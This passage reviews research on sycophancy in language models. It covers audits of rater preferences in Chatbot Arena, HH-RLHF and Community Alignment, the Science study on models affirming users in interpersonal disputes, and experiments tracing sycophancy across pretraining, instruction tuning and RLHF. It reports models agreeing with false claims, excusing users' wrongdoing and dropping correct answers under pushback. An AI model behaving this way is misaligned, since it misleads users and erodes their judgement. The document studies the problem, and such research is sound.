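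The margin also varied with how open the grader judged each user to be to disagreement. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was 21.8 points for users who seemed to want validation or treated the matter as settled, and 13.4 for users who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism had made an invalid claim, the margin was −3.5, so they chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

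### What raters notice

The seven-step scale picks up differences that may not matter, such as whether a correction is blunt or gentle. The grader's yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement is a more direct test of the reliability claim. In Chatbot Arena, voters chose a flagged answer over an unflagged one in 10.9% of pairs and an unflagged answer over a flagged one in 8.8%. The corresponding figures were 8.8% and 6.4% in HH-RLHF, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. In all other pairs, either both answers were flagged or neither was.

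Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that these gaps are small, and the gaps are weak evidence that people generally want flattery. But they also give little reason to hope that ratings will discourage inappropriate agreement. When only one answer in a pair was flagged, the flagged answer won about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. Even in Community Alignment, raters avoided inappropriate agreement no better than chance. Some of those choices may still have been sensible overall, since a flagged answer can be clearer or more complete than its rival.

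Raters did better with the opposite fault, inappropriate pushback, where an answer strongly challenges a valid claim. When the grader flagged only one of the two answers for this, that answer lost about 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 60% in the other two datasets. Users can often tell when an answer wrongly contradicts something they know, but they may not notice a problem when it agrees with their mistake. They may also dislike being contradicted. In either case, raters penalised unwarranted disagreement but penalised unwarranted agreement little or not at all, so training on their ratings would discourage the first more than the second.

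### Who the raters were and what they were asked

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because their raters had different tasks. Chatbot Arena visitors vote for the answer they like, and Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the more helpful one, but Community Alignment was designed to study how values vary between people, which may have led its annotators to think about what a good answer ought to say. The difference would matter most in conversations about a quarrel. A visitor who has just described a fight with a sister may vote as someone involved in it, while an annotator thinking about values may judge it more like an outsider.

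The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has randomly assigned these instructions to raters judging the same answers. The datasets also differ in many other ways. About 37% of the Community Alignment conversations include a claim about the user's own character or abilities, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena also has the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement. Language doesn't seem to explain the contrast, since the margin in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points.

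As the possible harm from wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps the crowdworkers took more care over serious questions, while Arena visitors with a serious problem had more reason to want their own view to be right. The audit provides no way to tell this explanation from a difference in the questions themselves.

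American annotators in Community Alignment favoured agreement with the user by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims but only 3.4 on valid ones, the reverse of the pattern in the datasets as a whole. On contested claims about the user's own character or abilities, the margin was −14.2, so these annotators often preferred to see the user challenged. The figure for invalid factual claims is based on 375 comparisons from about 125 choices. Counting the three comparisons from each choice as one gives a rough 95% interval of −2 to +22 points. That range is too wide to establish a preference for false agreement, but the result makes it risky to assume that annotators recruited to represent diverse values will reliably favour correction.

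In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that long exposure to stressful or distressing work changes which answers raters prefer, and that averaging ratings wouldn't remove a change most raters shared. The paper includes a plan for testing this but no data yet.

### How far to trust the labels

All these findings depend on labels from language models. To test their grader, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three members of the team label 299 prompts and answers for inappropriate agreement. The grader matched the majority label on 275 of them, or 92%. It flagged all 131 answers that the majority had flagged, plus 24 that the majority had not. On another 99 examples labelled by five experts, it agreed 92.9% of the time. The human labellers discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, which probably made the target clearer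 than one person's first judgement would be.

These tests cover the yes-or-no flag, but the margins depend on a harder judgement about which of two answers is more agreeable. Two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded many of the same pairs. Any two graders gave the same verdict (the first answer, the second or a tie) only 54 to 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.29 and 0.41. Even on the flag, the graders agreed only 71 to 78% of the time, which suggests that real preference data are harder to grade than the examples in the human test.

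The margin was positive in every dataset with all three graders, ranging from 8.6 to 10.2 points in Chatbot Arena, 7.1 to 10.6 in HH-RLHF and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. This check covers only the totals for each dataset, so the 23.4-point figure for invalid moral claims still comes from one grader.

Grader errors may partly explain why the measured preference for agreeable answers is weak. If the grader sometimes misjudges which answer is more agreeable, regardless of which one the rater chose, the errors pull the margin towards zero. Errors about whether the user is right similarly shrink the measured difference between right and wrong users, because some users end up in the wrong group. A systematic error could instead exaggerate the preference, for instance if the grader mistook fluent answers for agreeable ones and raters liked fluency.

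Sharma and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF controlled for tone, relevance and other features but did not record whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recorded this in their audit of the same dataset but lacked those controls, so the more agreeable answers may also have been longer, more confident or better written. A regression that let the weight on agreement vary with whether the user's claim was valid would address both problems, using data that are already public.

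### What a small, local bias can support

The audits reasonably support the reliability claim, since ratings seem to favour the worse answer in many of the flagged pairs. How much this matters depends on what people use the assistant for. The lean on invalid moral claims would hardly affect a coding assistant but would be a serious problem for a chatbot that people often consult about family disputes. A developer who looked only at Chatbot Arena's overall margin of 8.6 points would miss this difference.

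The audits provide much less evidence for the causal claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the preference data they audited. Their margin is a count of votes, which can differ, even in sign, from the average log-odds that sets the reward gap. A positive margin makes a positive reward gap more likely but does not show how large it is.

A small lean in preference data also has to be weighed against the rest of a model's training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* compares these sources without requiring a grader to label each answer. For each of three open models, the researchers calculated a "sycophancy direction", which is the average difference in the model's internal activity between answers that agreed with a user's opinion and answers that did not. Pushing the model's activity along this direction made two of the models clearly more sycophantic but barely changed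 the third, OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how strongly each set of training data activated the direction.

In all three model families, the preference data leaned towards sycophancy by this measure, since the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones. But the example answers that the models had earlier learned to imitate scored about as high as the preference data in one family, higher in another and lower in OLMo 3. There were also 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples, counting repeats. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family all consisted of example answers.

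The number of examples is only a rough guide to their influence. Imitation teaches a model to reproduce whole answers, whereas preference training teaches it the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one, so a few thousand pairs that differ consistently might have a large effect. The sycophancy direction may also pick up more than sycophancy. By Blank and colleagues' count, the chosen answers for OLMo 3 endorsed the user's stance slightly less often than the rejected ones, yet they score higher on the direction. This may be because the direction responds to the general style of the larger model that wrote many of the chosen answers, including a warmth that raters or graders wouldn't count as agreement.

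## Experiments on whether people prefer flattering answers

Unlike researchers auditing existing answers, experimenters can write the answers themselves, keep the style roughly similar and decide who reads which one. They can also choose questions on which the agreeable answer is clearly worse, the kind of case the reliability claim depends on.

### Persuasive agreement with false beliefs

Sharma and colleagues tested this with their 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit popular errors from models, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true.

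Each misconception had three possible replies. A short correction told the user the belief was false, and a fuller correction also explained why. The sycophantic reply agreed with the user as persuasively as possible, and the researchers picked it from 4,096 drafts by best-of-N sampling.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first scored replies to misconceptions with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. That model had been trained on human ratings of helpfulness and AI ratings of harmlessness. For 95% of the misconceptions, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a short correction. That figure probably overstates how much the model favoured agreement, since the short correction contained no explanation and the model may have favoured detail. Agreement usually scored below a fuller correction that explained the error, but on the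 hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

Five crowdworkers then judged each pair, choosing between persuasive agreement and the fuller correction without being allowed to look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and nobody was flattering them, so their errors probably came from being unable to tell which answer was true. This fits one of the explanations Shapira and colleagues give for biased ratings, that an agreeing answer can look correct to the rater.

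Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could select truthful answers from the output of a model they had instructed to be sycophantic. Even when the reward model chose from 4,096 drafts for each of the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its selections endorsed the error. A perfect judge would have selected such an answer only about 25% of the time. For roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model therefore chose an answer that endorsed the error when a truthful one was available.

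The test favours agreement by design, because only the sycophantic replies were selected from thousands of drafts. It shows how well ratings hold up against the most convincing version of an error, which matters because strong optimisation would search for such versions. The results can't be used to estimate how often raters misjudge ordinary answers.

### How often models side with the user

Fact-checking can't settle most requests for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, examines how models respond when users describe their own conduct. The researchers tested 11 models available in 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and seven open models. GPT-4o labelled each reply as explicitly approving of the user's action, explicitly disapproving, or neither.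 The main measure is the share of approving replies among those that took a side.

| Prompts | Number | Approval by people | Average approval by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

The headline finding is that AI "affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans", which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats as "49 percent more likely than a human". People approved 39% of the time, while the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* gives rates of 77% to 94% for individual models on requests for advice. The average gap is therefore about 48 percentage points, and the models approved more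 than twice as often as people did. The quoted wording understates this difference, because a rate 49% higher than people's would be only about 58%.

The Decoder correctly reports that the published chart shows models 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate. The figure of 49 seems to be an average over two sets of prompts, since Stanford (2026) applies it to the advice requests and the Reddit posts together. It must be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

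That zero arises because the researchers selected only posts where the top comment had found the author in the wrong. The 51% therefore measures how often models excused people whom Reddit had already condemned, and doesn't compare models with a typical human adviser. On the harmful statements, the rate ranged from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek, both open models.

The approval rates also exclude replies that took no explicit side, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's replies to requests for advice and 68% of the human ones. Rates over all replies can be calculated from the preprint's counts. People explicitly approved in 12% of their replies and explicitly disapproved in 19%, while the models approved in 11% to 40% and disapproved in only 2% to 7%. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, approved about as often as people and differed only in how rarely they disapproved. Training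 on ratings could produce this pattern if raters marked down criticism, even if they gave no extra credit for praise.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human baseline. Meng objected that highly rated online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). The researchers concede in their reply that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They chose the judgments of outsiders because many users expect a neutral opinion, and they report similar results with crowdworkers. It is still unknown whether models are more indulgent than a user's friends.

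### Affirming or condemning the user

The three experiments in the *Science* study compare AI replies with other AI replies, so the baseline doesn't matter for them. In the first, 804 people each read one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit and imagined being the person who had posted it. In one dilemma, a man at his brother's house for Christmas tells relatives that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Reddit users had judged the poster in the wrong in all four cases, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster.

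The affirming answer was GPT-4o's own reply. For the condemning answer, the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply in the same style supporting the Reddit verdict. Participants read one reply, wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated both the situation and the reply. A second experiment gave another 801 people the same dilemmas and told some of them that a human had written the reply.

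The third experiment used real disputes. The researchers recruited 800 people who could recall a familiar kind of conflict, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and had them discuss it with GPT-4o for eight turns. One version of the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had hidden instructions to treat them as the opposite. Both were instructed to stay polite and empathic. The ratings used scales from 1 to 7, and the table gives the average after affirmation minus the average after condemnation.

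| Rating | First vignette experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to make repairs | −1.45 (28%) | −0.49 (10%) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.42 (9%) | +0.46 (9%) |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.54 (13%) | +0.61 (13%) |

The second vignette experiment gave similar results. Feeling right rose by 43% and rated quality by 15%, while willingness to make repairs (apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour) fell by 21%. Three quarters of the messages from people who had read a condemning reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with half of those from people who had read an affirming one.

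The effect on ratings is clear but modest. In the live chat, the published confidence interval implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, then about 59% of the time a randomly chosen user whom the AI affirmed would rate it higher than a randomly chosen user whom it condemned. That is close to the lean in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with ties excluded, although participants in this experiment each saw only one version and did not choose between two.

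Few participants seem to have recognised the affirming model as biased. In their written impressions of the AI in the live chat, 7% of the affirmed group and 8% of the condemned group described it as objective or unbiased. In the second vignette experiment, people rated replies lower when they thought an AI wrote them, but those replies influenced them just as much. Affirmation had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective.

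The first vignette experiment also varied the tone of the replies, making half sound like a close friend and leaving the rest plain. The friendly tone barely changed how much affirmation shifted people's sense of being right, but it may have reduced affirmation's advantage in the ratings. In the preprint's regression, affirming replies scored 0.64 points higher for quality in the plain tone but only 0.22 higher in the friendly one. For moral trust, meaning belief in the AI's honesty and goodwill, the advantage fell from 0.61 to about zero.

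Only the change in moral trust remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. The pattern still suggests that telling people kindly that they are in the wrong could lower ratings much less than telling them coldly. It also fits the distinction Isley and colleagues draw between considerate language and sycophancy.

### Neutral and default answers

These experiments compared affirmation only with condemnation, so they cannot show whether affirmation raised the ratings or condemnation lowered them. They also cannot show whether affirmed people became too sure of themselves or condemned people became too apologetic. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and report that people often took "neutral" replies as tacit approval.

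In a later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng and Lee, added a neutral chatbot. They had GPT-4o answer without a set stance, then used a second pass to remove any validating language. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal problem and talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Dislike of criticism can't fully explain this, because people could also have chosen the neutral chatbot.

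The reasons people gave for their choice are as informative as the choice itself, but preference data would not record them. People who picked the affirming chatbot were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging one were more likely to call its advice objective.

The effect on people's judgment looks less certain when an affirming chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other party more, or try less hard to see the other side, than a neutral conversation did. The *Science* experiments measured different things, feeling in the right and willingness to make repairs, so this is not a failed replication. But it raises the possibility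 that much of the difference in those experiments came from condemnation prompting people to reconsider. If so, an affirming chatbot may do little more harm than one that takes no side.

Developers might care more about a comparison with an ordinary assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three contested policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, while staying respectful. The other two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly.

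On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version below the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the default, which was already quite agreeable. The default matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time on three standard tests, where 50% would mean no lean toward that view. Ratings like these would give a developer a reason to train away from the objective version, but not to make the default more flattering. With about 50 people in each group, though, the study could have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

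Naveed and Fain also tested how well each version kept to a correct answer when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. On neutral questions, all four versions were about equally accurate. Users liked the objective version least, although it was the most reliable under pressure. Their ratings did not distinguish the default from the strongly sycophantic version, even though the default finished with the right answer far more often.

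The participants never saw those failures, however, because they were discussing matters of opinion, on which a chatbot that gives in makes no visible mistake. Naveed and Fain note that they can't tell whether users would still prefer the less accurate versions if accuracy and approval were both at stake in the same conversation. Their instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement.

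### When users dislike flattery

Some users notice sycophancy and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT in which people complain that its praise means nothing because it would validate any position. Some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their work came from flattery. About 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust. Other users welcomed the validation and compared it to therapy. The discussions cannot be used to estimate how many users come to distrust flattery, because people who post such complaints have already noticed the problem.

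Whether people object to flattery or rate it higher may depend partly on whether they can see that it is wrong. Someone who submits two incompatible business plans and hears that both are brilliant has a reason to doubt the praise, but someone who hears that they were right to leave a sibling out of a party may never get comparable evidence. Even on tasks with a right answer, the people who most need to see the error may not notice it. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

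What people say they want from AI is a poor guide to what they choose. In an international survey cited by Naveed and Fain, people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The 228 people surveyed by Ibrahim and colleagues said that when seeking advice, they cared much less about getting emotional support and validation from an AI than from someone close to them. Yet participants in the choice experiment mostly preferred the chatbot that offered such support and validation. A user can sincerely object to flattery and still enjoy a flattering reply that they don't recognize as flattery.

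The appeal of flattering answers might also fade with repeated use, but most of the experiments lasted only one session. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had none. Users of the affirming chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful, and their sense of being understood grew over time. The researchers saw no sign that people tired of it. But the chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so users had less chance to catch it contradicting itself than they would with an assistant they used for months on the same project.

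The evidence that people prefer flattering answers is also stronger in what they say than in what they do. The higher return ratings in the *Science* study are stated intentions, and the study did not track whether anyone came back. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the sycophantic ones. In the three-week trial, people dropped out at similar rates whichever chatbot they had, although payment for completing sessions may have hidden a difference. These experiments do not provide the evidence of actual use needed to support the argument that sycophancy gives developers a commercial advantage.

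Noticing sycophancy may not protect people from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot without reducing its effect on them. If that holds more widely, a drop in ratings after users learn about sycophancy would not mean the answers had become less harmful.

### Ratings and outcomes

If two replies give equally good advice and one is kinder, people have good reason to prefer the kinder one and developers to reward it. A preference for flattery is therefore evidence against the reliability of satisfaction ratings only when an independent standard shows that the preferred answer is worse.

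That standard is the facts in the misconception test and the judgment of Reddit users in the vignette experiments. The Reddit judgment is less secure than a fact because it reflects the norms of one online community, and the researchers picked only four cases, all of which GPT-4o had judged differently from the Reddit users. Still, people gave higher ratings to replies that contradicted the Reddit judgment, as the reliability claim predicts.

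The live chat has no comparable standard, because nobody independently judged who was at fault in the participants' conflicts, and the researchers chose kinds of dispute in which either side might have a case. A participant who had done nothing wrong but was told their behaviour was "morally unacceptable" would have been right to give a low rating. Being less willing to apologise is harmful only if an apology is due. The live chat therefore shows that people's preference for affirmation extends to their own disputes, but it adds little evidence that the answers they preferred were worse.

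Many people want comfort when they discuss a personal problem, which complicates the comparison. In another passage quoted by Simanaitis, Meng warns that reducing sycophancy "could also diminish the perceived empathy and usability that drive adoption". On this view, a high satisfaction rating may correctly record that the user felt better. Cheng and colleagues agree in their reply that researchers need to separate emotional validation from other influences, and point out that a warm tone did not account for the effects they found. Their reply answers the suggestion that warmth alone changed people's judgments, but leaves open how much developers should value the comfort that affirmation gives.

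In the three-week trial, people felt better after talking to the affirming chatbot and were more inclined to act on its advice, even though a content analysis found that this advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. Three weeks later, they felt no better understood by other people than users of the neutral chatbot did, and were no more willing to admit they might be wrong. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. The ratings appear to have reflected the immediate experience accurately but to have been a poor guide to longer-term effects.

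All of these chatbot trials recruited Americans and took place in English. People elsewhere may weigh tact against frankness differently, or expect different behavior from an adviser.

The gap between ratings and outcomes may not appear in every kind of task. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people draft two emails, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revise each with feedback from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An AI grader scored the drafts without knowing which version had given the feedback. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and their final quality did not differ detectably between the versions. Choosing the more flattering assistant does not seem to have made these short, simple emails worse.

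## Experiments on whether training causes sycophancy

The experiments on people show what users reward, but none of them trained a model on the ratings it collected. To find out whether ratings make a model more sycophantic, researchers would ideally train two copies of one model with the same prompts and algorithm, one on people's satisfaction ratings of a set of answers and the other on fact-checkers' judgments of the same answers. If the first copy then sided with mistaken users more often, the ratings would be the cause, since nothing else differed. Comparing both with a copy given neither kind of training would show whether either kind had increased sycophancy.

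No published study seems to meet all these conditions. Some studies used human ratings but had no second copy for comparison, while others controlled the comparison tightly but took their reward from AI models.

### Optimising against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues had the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, so they could test a commercial training signal directly. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy. In the feedback test, a user asks for comments on an argument, and the researchers measure how much more positive the comments are when the user claims to like the argument or to have written it than when the user disowns it. In the answer test, the user tentatively suggests an answer to a factual question, and the researchers measure how much this changes the model's accuracy. In the mimicry test, the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the researchers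 count how often the model repeats the mistake without correcting it, for instance by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath.

The first experiment used best-of-N sampling. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Picking from more answers reduced sycophancy in the answer and mimicry tests, so the reward model must have tended to score less sycophantic answers higher on those prompts.

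The researchers also tracked Claude 2 during its reinforcement learning. Sycophancy rose in the feedback and mimicry tests as training went on, although mimicry had fallen under best-of-N with the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues leave the reason for this difference open. The two experiments started from different models. Best-of-N also applied the reward model to the test prompts themselves, whereas reinforcement learning used Anthropic's mix of training prompts, so its effect on the test prompts depended on how the model generalised.

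The reinforcement learning run is more direct evidence on whether training causes sycophancy, because it measures what training did to a real product. But it compares one model before and after training, with no copy trained on a different reward, so the increase in sycophancy could have come from the human judgments of helpfulness, the AI judgments of harmlessness that Anthropic mixed with them, or the choice of prompts. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before this stage began. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy would have removed it, and that this did not happen. That is good evidence that the reward failed to correct existing sycophancy, which is a weaker claim than that the reward caused it.

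For the best-of-N test, the researchers also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by placing a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation it scored. Selection with the original reward model reduced two kinds of sycophancy compared with no selection, but it consistently produced more sycophantic answers than selection with the altered model. In the misconception test, selection also reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions it left about three times as many sycophantic answers as an ideal reward model would have. Whether these results support the causal claim depends on whether the original reward is compared with no selection or with a better reward.

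### How often agreement earns a higher score

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* covers a wider range of reward models. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar sets, and added pressure from a user who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to endorse the user's error in 64 and to correct it in the other 64. They then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models.

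On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user received a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The share was slightly larger when the user objected to an earlier answer, and similar across question sets and reward models. Every agreeing answer was wrong by design, so on these prompts the worse answers received the higher reward. On the other 60 to 70%, correcting answers scored at least as well, so training on these rewards would usually push a model towards the truth.

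Training can increase agreement overall even when the reward favors correction on most prompts. Suppose agreement receives 0.5 more reward than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.5 less on the rest. Suppose also that the model initially agrees 40% of the time in the first group, where it is uncertain, and 5% of the time in the second, where it is well informed. By the weak-pressure approximation at β = 1, agreement rises by 12 percentage points in the first group and falls by about 2.4 in the second, for an average rise of about 2.7 points across all prompts. Real errors may well follow this pattern, because Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged least reliably on the misconceptions to which Claude 2 assigned the highest probability of being true.

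Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gaps predicted the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a model trained to follow instructions by imitating example answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had. This was partly to be expected, because they used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to choose the answers. It was not guaranteed, however, because a different model had written the answers used for sorting. The gap therefore seems to depend more on the question and the reward than on one model's wording.

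Across the full set of prompts, the instruction-tuned model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. That agrees with the causal claim, but it is another before-and-after comparison. A public reward model may have learned from AI judgments as well as human ones, so these gaps are better evidence about the rewards developers use than about human ratings in particular.

### Training on reactions from real users

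The comparison by Han and colleagues at Meta comes closest to isolating a signal from real users, because its three models differ only in the weight on predicted heart reactions. Across ten earlier updates of the chatbot, the predicted rate of hearts correlated at 0.95 with the rate in live use. Ten updates is a small sample, but even a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Hearts also correlated with long-term user retention.

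Han and colleagues nevertheless advise against using the heart score alone, because it "would over-weight a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone". They recommend using it to decide on changes to the model only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety. This advice comes close to the reliability claim, and it comes from a developer that built the signal and found it useful.

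A positive tone is weaker evidence that training causes sycophancy, because a reply can be cheerful and still contradict the user. More hearts after training could mean more warmth, more agreement with mistakes, or more friendly goodbyes. To tell these apart, researchers would have to give all three models prompts in which the user is mistaken and count how often each agrees.

### Sycophancy in models that have had no preference training

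If a model already flatters users before anyone rates its answers, training on ratings cannot be the only cause. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this is true of base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger PaLM base models, and more of it after instruction tuning, which uses example answers instead of ratings. The same year, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests by Perez and colleagues on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.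 Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

Yao and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how studies measure sycophancy. Most count how often a model changes its answer, which depends both on how much the user's claim influences the model and on how strongly the model favored its original answer. Suppose a base model's correct answer leads a wrong one by 1 in log-odds, and a user's suggestion reduces the lead by 1.5, so the model switches to the wrong answer. After further training, the lead is 4 and the same suggestion reduces it by 3. The model now keeps its answer, although the suggestion had twice the influence. Anyone who counted only changed answers would conclude that training had made the model less deferential.

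Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities that 13 versions of open models gave to each option in multiple-choice questions. They found that shifting towards an endorsed answer and giving way to an objection had different origins. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that somebody endorsed in the prompt, and it shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. Later training changed the size of these shifts and made the models firmer in their answers. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers. Every model with assistant training gave way more often than its own base model, even on questions where the two had been equally certain.

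The first behaviour could arise without ratings, since a model could learn to trust professors from ordinary text. It may not be a fault when the source is reliable. The second behaviour is more plausibly an effect of ratings. However, its absence from base models doesn't establish which stage of training produced it, because "assistant training" includes imitation of example answers as well as preference training.

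Huang and Cai (2026) reach a different conclusion in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. In most of the 30 training histories they followed, models already gave way to disagreement before assistant training began. They tested 741 saved versions of models from these histories on moral scenarios, such as a user putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, and the user then disagreed, asked whether the model was sure, or made a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark. From the base model to the released one, this difference typically changed by about 11 percentage points, up in some cases and down in others.

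Differences between the two studies could explain their conflicting results. Yao and colleagues tested answers that the model had chosen and got right, whereas Huang and Cai assigned verdicts that the model might never have given, and a model may abandon those more easily. Huang and Cai also counted a change of verdict as giving way whether or not the original verdict was right.

The meaning of "base model" has also changed, since pretraining can now include data containing instructions and answers. When OLMo 3's developers added such data in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining, the measure of giving way to a stated opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps. In the Swiss model Apertus, it stayed low until fine-tuning on example answers, then rose from 10 to 27 points. Sycophancy in a recent base model may therefore come from text that resembles conversations with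 an assistant, rather than from the way people talk to each other on the internet.

Huang and Cai also found that models that give way at similar average rates can do so in very different scenarios. They tried to predict which scenarios would sway the released version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. Using the version saved after its preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the error left after accounting for the model's unpressured answers. Using a different assistant built on the same base model removed only 19%. A late version should resemble the final one, but the contrast with the other assistant suggests that assistant training largely determines which scenarios a model gives way on, even when it barely changes the overall rate.

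### Scores before and after each stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* compares the stages most directly, using three tests on each saved version of three small open models. In the first, a user disputes a correct answer in mathematics or medicine with increasingly forceful rebuttals, including invented arguments and citations. The score is the rate at which the model adopts a wrong answer. The second test measures agreement with users' opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where 50% would mean no lean either way. The third averages four measures of social sycophancy. In the table, "examples" means fine-tuning on example answers, and all figures are percentages.

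| Test and model | Base | After examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning answers: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoning answers: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoning answers: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
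| Social sycophancy: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

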